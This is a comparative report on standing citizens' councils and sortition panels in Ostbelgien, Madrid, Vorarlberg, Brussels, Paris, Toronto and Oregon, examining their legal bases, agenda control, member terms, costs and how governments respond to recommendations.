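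According to the repeal memo, the four sessions in 2019 cost €144,259, and the money would now be spent on all residents instead of 49. The total is a little misleading because more than half of it went on the first session, including €42,350 for the venue. The other three averaged under €24,000. Eight sessions a year at that rate would cost about €190,000, which is within the range that Ostbelgien spends, even though the city is much larger than Ostbelgien.

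Vox councillor Javier Ortega Smith objected to the whole idea, calling such bodies a "democratic fraud" because residents already take part in decisions through the councillors they elect. This objection would apply even if the Observatory were cheap and perfectly representative.

Opposing the repeal, Pedro Barrero of the PSOE argued that a body that had met only a handful of times had not had time to prove itself, and that letting councillors monitor their own work was a joke. Ignacio Murgui of Más Madrid, Carmena's new party, said that participation and transparency belong together, so the government didn't need to sacrifice one for the other. Villacís replied that there had been no formal objections to the repeal. She may have been right about the formal stage, which ran over Christmas, but she left out the November comments.

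The committee approved the repeal by 8 votes to 6, with PP, Ciudadanos and Vox in favor and Más Madrid and the PSOE against. The government planned to follow the repeal with a mayoral decree making the Observatory an administrative reporting body again. Some of the Observatory's members protested by holding a session in the square outside the old city hall, and left-wing politicians joined them. The alliance was natural, but it can't have helped the Observatory look independent.

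The repeal was also democratic in an ordinary sense. Villacís pointed out that her party had opposed the body before the election and was now keeping its promise. A legal basis strong enough to prevent the repeal would have let a departing majority, four months before an election, bind its successor to an idea that only two parties supported.

The Observatory's earlier history makes its legal rank look even less important. The 2006 reporting body rested on a mayoral decree, which a mayor can withdraw alone, yet it lasted more than ten years, according to the draft repeal text (Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Proyecto inicial de Reglamento Orgánico por el que se deroga el Reglamento*). It had not met for several years when Carmena's government abolished it in 2017. Nobody had much reason to attack a body that did so little, whereas the 2019 Observatory could have forced votes on the government's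 own policies.

### Vorarlberg's panels and the constitutional clause

Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state, has held more than 45 short panels since 2006 for the state, its regions and its municipalities, but it had no permanent lottery-selected council to abolish. Mehr Demokratie's *Uncertain future for mini-publics in Vorarlberg* gives the usual panel size as 12 to 16 people, smaller than the 20 to 50 in some comparisons. Members meet for a day and a half, then present their conclusions at a public meeting.

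In 2013 the state added a clause to its constitution promising to support other forms of "participatory democracy" alongside petitions and referendums. The clause doesn't mention citizens' panels, or a budget or office to run them. Those practical details are in a directive that the state government issued the same year, which sets out how to run a panel and allows 1,000 residents to demand one.

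The panels had therefore been running for seven years before the constitution mentioned participation. The clause recognised what officials and politicians were already doing, so it is hard to credit the clause with keeping the practice going.

### The 2025 reorganisation

The conservative ÖVP governed Vorarlberg with the Greens until the last state election, then formed a coalition with the far-right FPÖ. A few months later, the state decided to dissolve the Office for Voluntary Engagement and Participation by mid-2025. The office had grown out of an environmental information service founded in 1992 and had organised or supported many of the panels.

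The government presented the decision as part of a savings drive that would free resources for other subjects. It moved the work on participation to a unit for administrative reform and promised that nobody would lose their job. The Greens called the decision a "dismantling" of the office. The critics have some support, since the staff stayed on the payroll and the immediate savings were probably small. But the office was the first of several that the state intended to review, and keeping the staff meant keeping people who knew how to run a panel.

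The government was also reviewing the directive in 2025. The review could matter more than the closure, because the right of 1,000 residents to demand a panel depends on the directive. The government could raise the number of signatures or drop the right and still claim, with some justification, that it supports participatory democracy in other ways.

The panels continued. The Social Democrats, who were in opposition, proposed one on the future of democracy, and on 7 May 2025 the state parliament instructed the government to hold it. According to partizipation.at's *Bürger:innenrat* (2026), this was the first panel the parliament had convened, although it had been able to since 2006. The motion needed the governing parties to vote for it or at least abstain, so the new coalition was not determined to end the panels.

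The new unit ran the process. Residents could comment online for most of September, and the organisers invited about 600 randomly chosen people. Ten women and ten men, aged 18 to 73, met on 26 and 27 September. About 50 people discussed the results at a public meeting in October, and two panel members explained them to the parliament's legal committee in December. The panel asked for better political education, clearer information and regular citizens' panels. The government was due to tell them in autumn 2026 what it would do.

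The whole process cost €5,361, not counting staff. At that price, a government that dislikes the panels would gain little by abolishing them and can call fewer instead.

### What did the clause protect?

The clause did not protect the office, which is unsurprising given how little it requires. At most, it made it awkward for the government to renounce panels in public. When the broadcaster ORF asked, the government said they would continue. It might well have said the same without the clause, because the panels are cheap, well known abroad and familiar to the ÖVP, which had governed alongside them for years.

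The power of several institutions to call a panel was the more useful protection. In 2025 the parliament called one while the government was closing the office, and residents could have tried to do the same with 1,000 signatures. The governing coalition usually controls the parliament too, so the residents' right is more independent than the parliament's, and losing it in the review would do more damage.

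### The legal forms compared

| Legal form | Place | Who can undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional clause and government directive | Vorarlberg | Two-thirds of the state parliament for the clause; the government alone for the directive | Clause intact; office closed in 2025; panels continued |
| Decree of a regional parliament | Ostbelgien | A majority of the parliament | Survived elections in 2019 and 2024 |
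| State statute | Oregon | A majority in both chambers of the legislature | Still in law, but panels stopped when the money ran out |
| Rules of procedure | Brussels | A majority of the parliament concerned | Still in force after the 2024 elections, but little used |
| City regulation | Madrid | A majority of the city council | Repealed after the 2019 election |
| City council decision | Paris | A majority of the city council | Adopted in 2021; unclear whether the assembly still meets |
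| Administrative practice | Toronto | The planning division | Ended after a second group, at an unclear date |

The body with the strongest legal basis has not been the most secure. Only Vorarlberg has a constitutional clause, but Ostbelgien's council has done better under an ordinary decree. Brussels has kept its mixed committees under rules of procedure only. Madrid lost its Observatory even though it was based on the highest form of city law.

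A rule's legal rank only determines how hard it is to repeal, and most of these bodies stopped or declined without a repeal. Oregon's panels stopped because nobody paid for them. Vorarlberg closed its office by an administrative decision, and the parliaments in Brussels came to convene mixed committees only rarely. Madrid seems to be the only place where elected politicians had to vote to end the body, and even there the city had withdrawn most of its support before the vote.

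A legal basis protects a citizens' council better when it lets the next panel go ahead without a new political decision. In Ostbelgien, the council itself convenes the panels, former panel members fill its seats, and the secretary is on the parliament's permanent staff. To stop the panels, a hostile government would have to change the decree or cut the budget, and either would be visible. In Vorarlberg, a hostile government can simply not ask for a panel, and none takes place unless someone else asks.

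### Did cross-party support matter more?

Madrid and Ostbelgien are close to a natural comparison because both adopted their rules early in 2019, within a month of each other, and both held elections that May. In Ostbelgien all six parties had voted for the decree, and the council opened in September as planned. In Madrid only two parties had voted for the regulation, and the other parties abolished the Observatory when they won. According to Participedia, Lyn Carson and Arantxa Mendiharat, who designed an early version of the Madrid scheme, blame its quick end on the lack of support across parties. They have some interest in blaming the politics rather than the design, but the votes support their explanation.

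The other cases fit less well. In Brussels, no regional legislator voted against the mixed committees, though 25 abstained, and the rules have survived. Oregon's law passed despite substantial opposition and has also survived. Paris has not had a real test, because the mayor elected in 2026 belongs to the same party as his predecessor. In Vorarlberg, the ÖVP was in government before and after the change, so the panels never faced an entirely new government.

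El Herfi and colleagues recommend a stable legal framework and a clear commitment from all parties if Luxembourg creates a permanent body. They see the framework as a way to make that commitment last through changes of government. Madrid had no such commitment, and the regulation couldn't create one.

Still, other factors may partly explain both the agreement between parties and a council's survival. Ostbelgien is small, and its politicians work closely together, so a council might have survived there even after a divided vote. Parties also find it easier to agree on a body that doesn't threaten them. Ostbelgien's council can only ask politicians to act, while Madrid's Observatory could bypass them. A weaker Observatory might have won more votes in January 2019 and attracted less hostility afterwards.

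### How much can seven cases prove?

Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. The bodies differ in legal form and party support, but also in cost, power, age and the size of the place, so there are almost as many plausible causes as cases. Only Madrid's Observatory faced a new government formed by parties that had opposed it from the start. If that government had kept it, the evidence that cross-party support protects a council would look much weaker.

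Comparing legal forms directly can also make legal protection look less useful than it is. Carmena's government chose a high-ranking regulation because it expected its opponents to attack the Observatory. If other governments do the same, the bodies in most danger will tend to have the strongest legal protection. Madrid's regulation did force the new majority to go through a months-long public procedure and defend its reasons in a recorded debate. Toronto's planning panel had no such protection, so it could end without either.

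## Who chooses the questions?

The dispute over the Brussels biodiversity committee involved four powers. Residents proposed the topic, parliament selected it and worded the question, and some legislators tried to rule one site out of scope. People often call all four "agenda-setting", which hides how little a council may control. The power to propose is the weakest, because whoever selects the topic can ignore the proposal. For example, El Herfi and colleagues suggest that Luxembourg consider a permanent citizens' council that proposes topics, but such a council would have little control over the agenda if parliament could reject them all.

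| Place | Who proposes | Who selects | Who words the question | Who can rule a subject out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien | Residents, council members, party groups, the government and parliament's Bureau | Citizens' council, which must take at least one topic from the Bureau | Citizens' council | Citizens' council; also the Bureau, if the subject is outside the region's powers |
| Paris | City executive for the 2024 bill; members for the motion | Assembly members | Members, within the subject they picked | Executive, by leaving a subject off its list for the bill |
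| Brussels (mixed committees) | Legislators, or 1,000 residents by signature | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament |
| Madrid | Users of the city's website | Online support fixed the first topic; members could also pick city policies to examine | Author of the proposal; 40 of the 49 members could rewrite it | Unclear; members could vote a proposal down |
| Vorarlberg | Government, parliament, or 1,000 registered voters by signature | Whoever calls the panel | Unclear | Unclear |
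| Toronto | City planners | City planners | City planners | City planners |
| Oregon | Petitioners who get an initiative onto the ballot | Review commission, most of whose seats are for former panelists and moderators | Petitioners, who write the measure | State law, which limits reviews to initiatives |

In Vorarlberg, 1,000 voters can demand a panel. In Brussels, the same number of signatures only obliges the parliament's Bureau to consider a proposal, and the Bureau then defines the committee's task (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019, *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly*). The Brussels petitioners therefore hold only the first of the four powers, which explains why two groups disowned the committees they had asked for. The threshold is harder to reach in Vorarlberg, at about one signature for every 400 inhabitants, compared with one for every 1,200 in Brussels.

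### How Ostbelgien settles on a question

Ostbelgien gives citizens the most control. Its council is collecting topics until 18 December 2026 for the panel that starts in autumn 2027. It checks which proposals are admissible and publishes those for residents to vote on. BRF reports that the council will choose early in 2027, considering the vote count without being bound by it.

Permanenter Bürgerdialog in Ostbelgien's *Themenaufruf*, a one-page notice for residents, lists the rules for proposing a topic. A topic should be a problem with several possible solutions, so yes/no and either/or questions don't qualify. It should fall within the region's powers and affect as many residents as possible, which excludes matters that concern only one municipality. It must not be discriminatory or conflict with human rights. The person proposing it must live in the region and give a name and address.

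The 2019 decree lets the council pick a topic outside the region's powers in specially justified cases, but only if the Bureau approves. At least 16 of the council's 24 members must be present to word the question. They look for consensus and, if that fails, decide by two-thirds of those present, so 11 residents can determine what a panel will discuss. The decree clearly gives the job of wording the question to the council, although Mehr Demokratie describes the panel as doing it.

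The wording of the question matters. According to Enderle (2021), the first panel was asked, "How can care conditions for staff and those affected be improved?" This assumes that conditions need improving and doesn't mention what the region should give up to pay for better ones. The natural answer is a list of improvements, and the panel produced 14. An open question lets members propose solutions that nobody had put to them. But it also makes it easier for politicians to adopt only the recommendations that suit them, which is harder to do with a yes-or-no answer.

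### The change in Ostbelgien's rules

Under the original decree, residents needed 100 signatures to submit a topic. According to Velghe and colleagues, the parliament dropped this threshold because proposals rarely met it, and any resident's proposal can now qualify.

Ostbelgien required a hundred signatures to propose a topic, or one for every 770 inhabitants. The German city of Aachen, which also has a standing arrangement for citizens' panels, required proportionally fewer: 125 supporters in a population of about 250,000, or one in 2,000. Stadt Aachen records that 33 of 61 proposals got enough support in one yearly call for topics. Ostbelgien's threshold was less of a barrier than the ratio suggests, because any two council members could also propose a topic, including one they had heard from a neighbour.

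The other amendment, which matters more, requires at least one of the topics to come from the parliament's Bureau. Pesch reports that the council will be able to choose from three proposals, so the Bureau can't simply dictate the subject. The requirement presumably applies to each five-year term, since the region holds about one panel a year and the council is still asking residents for topics. The Bureau would then propose the topic for about one panel in five.

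Politicians could already propose topics under the old rules. The six party groups and the government could each submit three a year, for a maximum of 21. The council could ignore all of these proposals, which the new rules don't allow.

The argument for the change is that advice is more useful when politicians are about to act. Parliament wanted to communicate better with the citizens and ask for their views on subjects it would deal with in the following months. The 2017 childcare trial had been badly timed. After its first weekend, the government published a plan it had already prepared, which upset some participants. A panel has a better chance of influencing the government's plan if it meets before the plan is written.

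Aachen made the same argument in February 2026 and went further. Its administration complained that many topics had been too general or unrelated to upcoming city decisions, which made the recommendations hard to carry out. Under the new procedure, described in *New rules for citizens' assemblies in Aachen*, city staff draw up a list of questions, partly from residents' suggestions. The party groups on the city council can then raise reasoned objections to individual topics, and residents vote on what is left. A committee that includes former panel members, which used to recommend topics, now only breaks ties.

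Velghe and colleagues think the Ostbelgien change could be positive, but they want people to watch how much control parliament takes over the agenda. For now, the council seems to have lost little control. It still chooses most of the topics and words every question, and all the party groups sit on the Bureau, so the government can't use the Bureau to push a topic of its own. The risk is probably that the Bureau's topics will be bland, because six parties will find it easiest to agree on subjects that embarrass none of them.

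The Aachen rules deserve more suspicion, since parties can remove a topic before the public votes. The next panel there spent four Saturdays in September on how to keep the city clean, according to Stadt Aachen's *Wie wird Aachen sauberer?*. That topic was unlikely to draw objections from any party, but the topics of the three earlier panels (shopping, family-friendliness and "balanced mobility") weren't especially controversial either, so it doesn't show that the new procedure has made the agenda more cautious.

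### Would dividing the powers prevent capture?

The two-body structure in Ostbelgien is a simple version of multi-body sortition, which Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont state legislator, set out in a 2013 article that drew on ancient Athens. He proposed splitting a legislature's work among several bodies, most of them chosen by lottery. An agenda council would pick the subjects, panels of volunteers would draft proposals, and a review panel would turn the proposals into a finished bill. A large jury, serving for only a few days, would hear the arguments for and against the bill and then vote in secret. Two further councils would look after the rules and the staff.

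Bouricius thought these tasks needed different people. Drafting a good bill takes time and an interest in detail, so the drafters will tend to be unusual, and they will grow attached to their text. The jury can be closer to a cross-section of the population because serving on it is less demanding. Jurors have no text of their own to defend, and nobody can spend years trying to win them over. David Van Reybrouck described the scheme at length in *Against Elections*. Ostbelgien adopted the separate agenda council but left the final vote with parliament.

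Capture means steering a public body towards the interests of a powerful group at the public's expense. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (Junius, 2025) reviews the dispute over whether selecting members by lottery makes capture harder. Supporters point out that members chosen by lottery don't need campaign money and leave before they can become career politicians. These members also have roughly equal status, so there is no party leader or minister whose support would win over the rest.

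The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick (2021) disagree. As Junius presents their argument, members who never face re-election have no strong incentive to resist pressure. They also can't deliberate well without facilitators, experts and staff, and somebody who wants to influence the result could work through any of these helpers. Other critics add that short terms keep members out of public view. Junius cites research finding that tighter term limits in US state legislatures shifted power from legislators to interest groups.

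The term-limits evidence is suggestive, but only part of it applies to citizens' panels. A legislator who must leave office soon may be looking for a job with one of those groups, while a truck driver on a panel already has a job. The evidence about inexperience does apply, because new legislators and new panel members both rely on whoever knows the subject. The argument about helpers is harder to answer, since nobody has found a way to run these panels without them.

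Having one body choose the topics and another answer them partly protects against lobbying. Suppose a lobby has a 30% chance of winning over each body. If it needs one to choose its topic and the other to give the answer it wants, its chance falls to 9%, provided the two are independent. If the same staff brief both, the lobby can concentrate on the staff, and its chance may be close to 30% again. Division also makes it easier for a lobby to block a proposal if either body can stop it. With independent bodies, the chance of blocking rises from 30% to 51%.

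### What Junius found in Ostbelgien

Junius tested these concerns in 17 interviews between March and May 2023, before the agenda rules changed. He spoke to two people who had designed the system, four council members, ten panel members and one employee of the parliament's administration. His framework identifies ways a powerful group might exert influence at each stage. Before deliberation, the group might influence the topic. During deliberation, it might work through facilitators, experts or participants. Afterwards, it might influence which recommendations politicians accept or how officials carry them out.

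The designers had given the council control of the agenda because they thought manipulation was easiest before a panel meets. Council members told Junius that in practice they often follow the permanent secretariat, which has organised many panels and knows how things work. They were happy with this and felt that the staff consulted them properly. The administration's employee was less comfortable and admitted to holding a good deal of "subtle power".

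Expert selection follows the same pattern. The secretariat draws up a list of experts, and the council had always accepted it. One member said the council would find it very hard to tell if the secretary manipulated the selection. The council meets about once a month for a small fee, so members understandably leave the preparation to a professional. To limit conflicts of interest, the organisers mostly use experts from Germany with no stake in the region, though they often struggle to find suitable ones.

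Each panel also depends on a single facilitator, a private consultant. Interviewees worried less about the panel members, since one corrupt member would be only one voice among many. The council can ask to exclude a panel member with a conflict of interest, but it had never used this power.

After deliberation, recommendations are open to cherry-picking mainly because panel members are tired and trust politicians. Few members want to go on to meetings in parliament, and those who do are mostly older, highly educated men. Several interviewees assumed that politicians know best which recommendations will work, which makes them less likely to object to cherry-picking. Officials then have to interpret recommendations whose purpose is sometimes unclear, and they told the administration's employee that they end up making many of the choices themselves.

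Junius still concludes that dividing power between several bodies makes capture less likely. In his best example, panel members and academic observers criticised a facilitator for steering the discussion too much. The secretariat called a meeting and heard all sides, and the facilitator was replaced.

This is encouraging, but it is one incident, and the participants treated it as a poor match between the facilitator and the group. Nobody suggested that the facilitator was working for an outside interest. The secretariat organised the meeting, so the episode shows that the system can correct a contractor whom the secretariat is willing to question, but not that anyone could correct the secretariat itself, where Junius found the most informal power. The employee did find it reassuring to answer to both the council and parliament.

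Junius studied perceived threats of capture. He found no proven instance of it, and he says that one case can't establish how common it is. Some interviewees had never considered the possibility until he asked, and he interviewed no politicians, facilitators or lobbyists. The interviews are good evidence of where a determined group could gain influence, but they provide little evidence of whether any group has tried. Few lobbies may have had reason to try in a region of 77,000 people.

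### Topics beyond an authority's powers, and topics it avoids

If citizens choose the questions freely, they may pick a subject that the authority can't act on, but if the authority chooses, it may leave out subjects it would rather not discuss. The cases fit this trade-off only loosely.

In several of the clearest examples of panels that went beyond an authority's powers, politicians had chosen or approved the topic: childcare in Ostbelgien's 2017 trial, homelessness in Paris, and the citizens' role in a crisis in Brussels. Letting politicians select the topic doesn't prevent this, because social problems don't follow the boundaries between levels of government.

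Avoidance is harder to study because a topic that nobody offers leaves no record. The attempt to keep the Brussels building site from being discussed became known only because the facilitators refused to go along with it. Toronto's planners never asked their panel whether the approach in the street guidelines was right. The Paris executive, however, offered policing and advertising as well as homelessness, which suggests it was willing to have contentious topics discussed.

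In both Brussels and Toronto, the broad topic was open for discussion and was narrowed only later, through the wording of the question or an attempt to exclude part of the subject. A council that chooses its topics but doesn't word its questions therefore has little protection against this narrowing.

A panel can salvage some of its work when a recommendation falls outside its government's powers, but it has no comparable way to recover a question that somebody removed before it met. In Ostbelgien, parliament can forward such a recommendation to politicians elsewhere in Belgium as a resolution. The third Paris assembly put its ideas about national institutions into a separate appeal. Neither route guarantees a result.

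This is a reason to let citizens choose and word the questions, and to limit the authority to checking whether a subject falls within its powers. Ostbelgien comes close to this, but its 2019 decree lets the Bureau refuse a topic outside the region's powers without giving reasons. Parliament, by contrast, must give reasons when it rejects a panel's recommendation.

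## How long do members serve, and who keeps the institutional memory?

In Ostbelgien, a full round of the process, from choosing a topic to checking what politicians did about it, can take close to two years, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Shortcut 7 The Ostbelgien Model*. The 2019 decree gave council members terms of 18 months. In a round that long, a member who served a single term could help choose a topic or hear the final report on it, but not both. Someone else has to remember why the council asked the question and what the minister promised, and shorter terms leave more of this to people who aren't members.

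| Place | Term | Meetings | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | A day and a half | One weekend, with an invitation to a follow-up months later | Unclear |
| Oregon | Three to five consecutive days | At least 24 hours in total | Roughly the state's average daily wage |
| Brussels (mixed committees) | Several weeks | Four to five days | €80 a day |
| Ostbelgien, panels | Three to six months | About five Saturdays | Same rates as the council |
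| Paris | About a year | 16 half-day workshops for the homelessness group, plus visits and full sessions | €50 per half-day |
| Madrid | One year | Four sessions in 2019 | €65 a session |
| Ostbelgien, council | 18 months under the 2019 decree | About one a month | €64, or €128 for more than four hours (2019 rates) |
| Toronto | About two years | 16 full days, including training | None |

Some of these terms are approximate. The first Paris assembly sat for about 16 months, and Madrid's new majority moved to repeal the Observatory before its first members had finished their year. A long term doesn't always mean a lot of work. The Paris workshops took eight days over a year, only about twice what an Oregon panelist does in a single week. Toronto required the most time from its members, who were unpaid.

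### Staggered terms in Ostbelgien

The decree staggers the council's terms so that some members always have experience. Eight of the 24 seats change hands every six months. Right after a rotation, eight members are new, eight have served for six months and eight for a year.

The average member has served six months just after a rotation and 12 months just before the next one. If all 24 members left together every 18 months, the average would climb from zero to 18 months and then drop back to zero. The average over time is nine months either way, so staggering avoids periods when every member is new but doesn't make the council more experienced overall.

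The chair changes even more often than the members. Niessen and Reuchamps report that nobody may chair the council for more than six months and that the post must alternate between men and women. The chair prepares meetings and leads discussions but has no other power.

In practice, the council has not kept to the six-month timetable. According to Velghe and colleagues, a third of the members leave after each panel. That would happen every six months if the region held two panels a year, but it has held about one. At that pace, a member who stays for three rotations serves about three years, twice the official term. The last founding members were due to leave after the third panel, which made its recommendations about 29 months after the council first met.

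The official timetable would have been hard to keep. It required 16 new council members a year from a yearly panel of only about 30, so more than half of all panel members would have had to join the council, unless some served twice. Replacing eight people a year requires only about a quarter of panel members to join.

When parliament revised the decree around its fifth anniversary, it aligned the length of council terms with the panels, Pesch reported. The BRF report doesn't give the new length, but council members might now normally be replaced after each panel.

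Slower rotation kept some founders on the council long enough to review the results of the care panel it had set up. Strict 18-month terms would have removed all of them before then. But slower rotation also meant that fewer people got a turn, and Velghe and colleagues say it took some time to achieve a healthy circulation of members.

### Why members miss meetings or leave

El Herfi and colleagues describe the usual trade-off in how long members serve. Members who meet over several months understand the subject better and write sounder recommendations, but they may tire of the work or drop out. A short process is easier to join but can leave people feeling rushed. This is plausible, but the study gives no dropout figures, and there is little evidence from individual places.

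Madrid's Observatory had good attendance even after the city announced its closure. But the figures cover only about eight months, and the threat may have made members more loyal.

Ostbelgien's early panels struggled more, largely because of the pandemic. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, followed the first two panels from beginning to end. Both had long interruptions and lost participants. The decree doesn't allow replacements for panel members who leave after deliberations have begun. The council is less likely to shrink because it fills vacancies by lottery from among former panel members.

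Absences also affected what the second panel wrote. The remaining members didn't want to remove ideas that absent colleagues had contributed, and the panel made 31 recommendations. Some of those ideas probably had nobody left to explain or defend them.

In the clearest account of resignations, members quit over a meeting with an elected official, and the length of their terms had little to do with it. Some council members met the official after the care panel to discuss training that combines school with work. They found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage" and resigned because they felt they were wasting their time. A better-prepared official might have kept them on the council. At a later meeting in parliament, they were accused of giving up. Politicians then began inviting the council to committee meetings more often, and Gebauer and colleagues saw no comparable dispute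 after the second panel.

Some forms of payment can help with attendance. The European Commission's citizens' panels pay up to €325, but only to people who attend every session. Germany's federal assemblies and Wallonia's mixed committees cover expenses such as travel and meals but pay no fixed allowance. Neither approach helps people who have to work on the day of a meeting. In Brussels, Magali Plovie has proposed "citizen leave", which would let members take time off work as jurors do.

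### What longer service does to members

A member who has had Toronto's training in planning no longer thinks quite like a randomly chosen resident, which is partly the purpose of the training. The membership also changes depending on who agrees to continue, and that change is less welcome.

The 30-member panel in the earlier example has nine graduates and 21 non-graduates, matching the population. If six of the graduates and seven of the non-graduates volunteer for a permanent council, a plain lottery among those 13 would give graduates 46% of the seats on average, compared with their 30% share of the population. The organisers corrected for who volunteered for the panel, but the same problem returns when panel members volunteer for the council.

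Ostbelgien's council risks becoming unrepresentative. The region's decree requires a balanced draw for the panels, but the article on the council mentions only a lottery among former panel members. Gebauer and colleagues noticed that people who had done their own research became a driving force on their panels, and that such personal investment led members to continue on the council. These people are useful for following up with ministers but are unlikely to be typical. That matters less for a council that sets the agenda than for a panel that writes recommendations.

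Short terms keep members from turning into career politicians, but they also give members less time to gain confidence. Velghe and colleagues found that participating once is often not enough for people who aren't used to politics or speaking in public. They may need longer before they feel able to take charge of the process, and a short term may end just as they become confident enough to disagree with the staff.

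### Recruiting people who have done it before

Overlapping terms let members pass on what the council has learned, and recruiting former panel members adds first-hand knowledge of panels. *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (Clarenne, 2023), a legal analysis of the Ostbelgien system, reports that the parliament considered recruiting them a mark of quality when it drafted the decree. Oregon's review commission also recruits former panelists, but this method depends on regular new panels, which Oregon no longer has.

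Sitting on a panel also doesn't teach members how to deal with a parliament. The Ostbelgien decree sets out the public hearings but not what the council should do between them. Gebauer and colleagues found that members had to invent a method and weren't sure what politicians expected of them. Members also felt overwhelmed by following up two panels at once and chose to hold only one per year. Parliament later wrote that pace into the decree.

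The mixed committees in Brussels have no equivalent group of experienced citizens. Clarenne compares the Ostbelgien council's organising work to that of a Brussels support committee of researchers and practitioners. When a Brussels committee ends, the people in official roles who remember it are these experts, the parliament's staff and, at least until the next election, the legislators who took part.

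### What the permanent secretary does

Ostbelgien's permanent secretary runs the lottery and organises the panels. She also attends the council's meetings as an adviser, prepares its decisions and carries them out. She drafts the budget, which both the council and parliament's Bureau must approve. The decree lets her request lists of residents from the municipalities for the lottery, and Clarenne explains that this access to personal data was one reason the region needed a decree.

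Anna Stuers has stayed in the post while the council's members have changed. Seven panels had finished by March 2026, enough to replace the entire council twice even at the slower pace.

Council members told Junius in 2023 that they relied on the secretariat, and Gebauer and colleagues had already seen this during the first two panels. Almost all the experts on the secretary's shortlists were local, and the members didn't ask for others. When the council was unsure how to follow up recommendations, the secretary suggested keeping a tracker and explained how parliament worked. The council would probably have done worse without this advice, even though relying on staff in this way makes it easier to capture the council through them.

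The moderator had a similar influence after the breaks. At the first meetings after each interruption, he summarised the progress and used his summary to set the agenda. He concentrated on the experts' points and generally passed over the citizens' points. Members who hadn't met for months would have found it hard to object, since few of them could have remembered the earlier discussions in detail. Toronto's staff used a simple safeguard against this by sending every member the written record to correct.

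Permanent staff are also no help if their knowledge doesn't reach the members. Neither early panel in Ostbelgien received a briefing on the region's powers or its existing policies on the panel's subject, though parliament's administration could have supplied much of that information. Gebauer and colleagues think the lack of a briefing may explain why some recommendations asked for things that already existed.

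The council can give the secretary instructions, but parliament's secretary general sets the criteria for the post and makes the appointment. A council that lost confidence in its secretary would need parliament's help to replace her. The arrangement also protects her from a group of members who want to push her out for giving unwelcome advice.

In Vorarlberg, members serve for a weekend, so the office's staff had nearly all the experience of running panels. The state closed the office in 2025.

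### What continuity costs

El Herfi and colleagues put the cost of the Ostbelgien system, including panels, at €140,000 to €240,000 a year, or €1.80 to €3.10 per inhabitant. They count about €90,000 of that as fixed costs, but Niessen and Reuchamps give €90,000 as the 2019 budget for the whole model, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

Members' fees are only a small part of this. If all 24 council members attended twelve short meetings a year, together they would receive about €18,400 at the 2019 rates, before travel costs. A panel of 30 that met for five full days would receive €19,200. The rest presumably goes on staff, facilitators, experts, venues and invitations, so cutting the fees would save little and would make it harder for people on low incomes to take part.

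Opposition parties in Brussels put the cost of a mixed committee at €150,000, 50% more than the regional parliament's figure, and each side has a reason to prefer its own number. Vorarlberg's panels cost far less, at €10,000 to €30,000 each. Ostbelgien's fixed costs alone would cover three to nine of them.

That comparison probably makes Vorarlberg look cheaper than it was. The published cost of its 2025 panel left out staff, and the usual range may also leave out most of the permanent office's salaries. Ostbelgien has a separate budget for its citizens' dialogue, which makes the cost of continuity easy to see but also gives opponents an obvious budget item to cut. Vorarlberg paid for continuity too, but much of the money was in the budget of an office that also did other work.

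## Must governments answer, and how much do they adopt?

A standing council can keep asking what happened to its recommendations, but this is useful only if someone has to answer. In four of the seven places, an authority has a duty to respond, and Brussels has two such duties.

| Body | Who answers | When | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien panels | Parliamentary committee and minister | About four to six weeks after the panel presents its recommendations, and again a year later | A position on each recommendation, with reasons for any they won't follow |
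| Brussels mixed committees | The parliamentary committee that took part | After six to nine months | A follow-up on the recommendations |
| Brussels climate assembly | Regional government | After three months and after twelve | A first response, then a progress report |
| Vorarlberg panels | State government | Unclear; about a year for the 2025 panel | A public reply to "concrete" recommendations |
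| Paris assembly | City executive | On receipt and a year later | Written answers; the city also publishes progress booklets |

Ostbelgien's duty to respond is the most demanding, because politicians have to meet the panel in public three times: to hear its recommendations, to answer them and to report on progress. Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024) point out in *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* that the decree requires parliament to give reasons only when it decides not to follow a recommendation.

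Parliament has kept roughly to this timetable. The sixth panel submitted its recommendations in November 2024 and held its third session on 5 February 2026, according to the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft. The seventh waited eleven weeks for its second session, though Christmas fell in between.

### What happens if nobody answers

None of these duties appears to carry a penalty, and no recommendation takes effect automatically if an authority fails to respond. The only remaining pressure on authorities is the risk of embarrassment, which works better in some places than in others.

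In Ostbelgien, the people who would complain are invited to the meeting where the committee answers a citizens' panel. When it answered the seventh panel in March 2026, a minister attended, along with another minister's chief of staff and legislators from four of the six parties, according to minutes from the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft. In Wallonia, by contrast, the new minister-president told a legislator that the mixed committee's recommendations were parliament's business, and nothing further came of them.

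The deadlines for responding to the Brussels climate assembly are the tightest, but they are only useful when the government can make commitments. The caretaker ministers who stayed on after the 2024 elections could hardly commit the region to a new food policy.

Vorarlberg's duty has a different weakness. *Vain kuumaa ilmaa?* (Kubanda 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Turku, notes that the government has to deal only with "concrete" recommendations, and that it is hard to tell in practice which ones qualify. Vorarlberg's short panels have no separate learning phase, so they tend to write in general terms, and the exemption may therefore cover much of what they produce.

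Even Ostbelgien's formal follow-up ends after about a year. According to Heinen and Schell, Mechtilde Neuens, a Socialist legislator who once took part in the citizens' dialogue, has said that some recommendations take longer and that the government should keep reporting on them.

### Ostbelgien's first two panels

The best evidence on what politicians do with recommendations comes from the panels on care and inclusive education. Gebauer and colleagues read parliament's 2022 final reports on both panels and classified the official response to each of the 45 recommendations. Two people coded each response independently, and the team discussed any disagreements.

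| Official response | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| "Exists already", but the authorities would promote it better | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| "Exists already", no action needed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 31 | 45 |

An earlier draft by Gebauer and colleagues listed 13 care recommendations, none of them refused. The published version lists all 14, one of which was refused.

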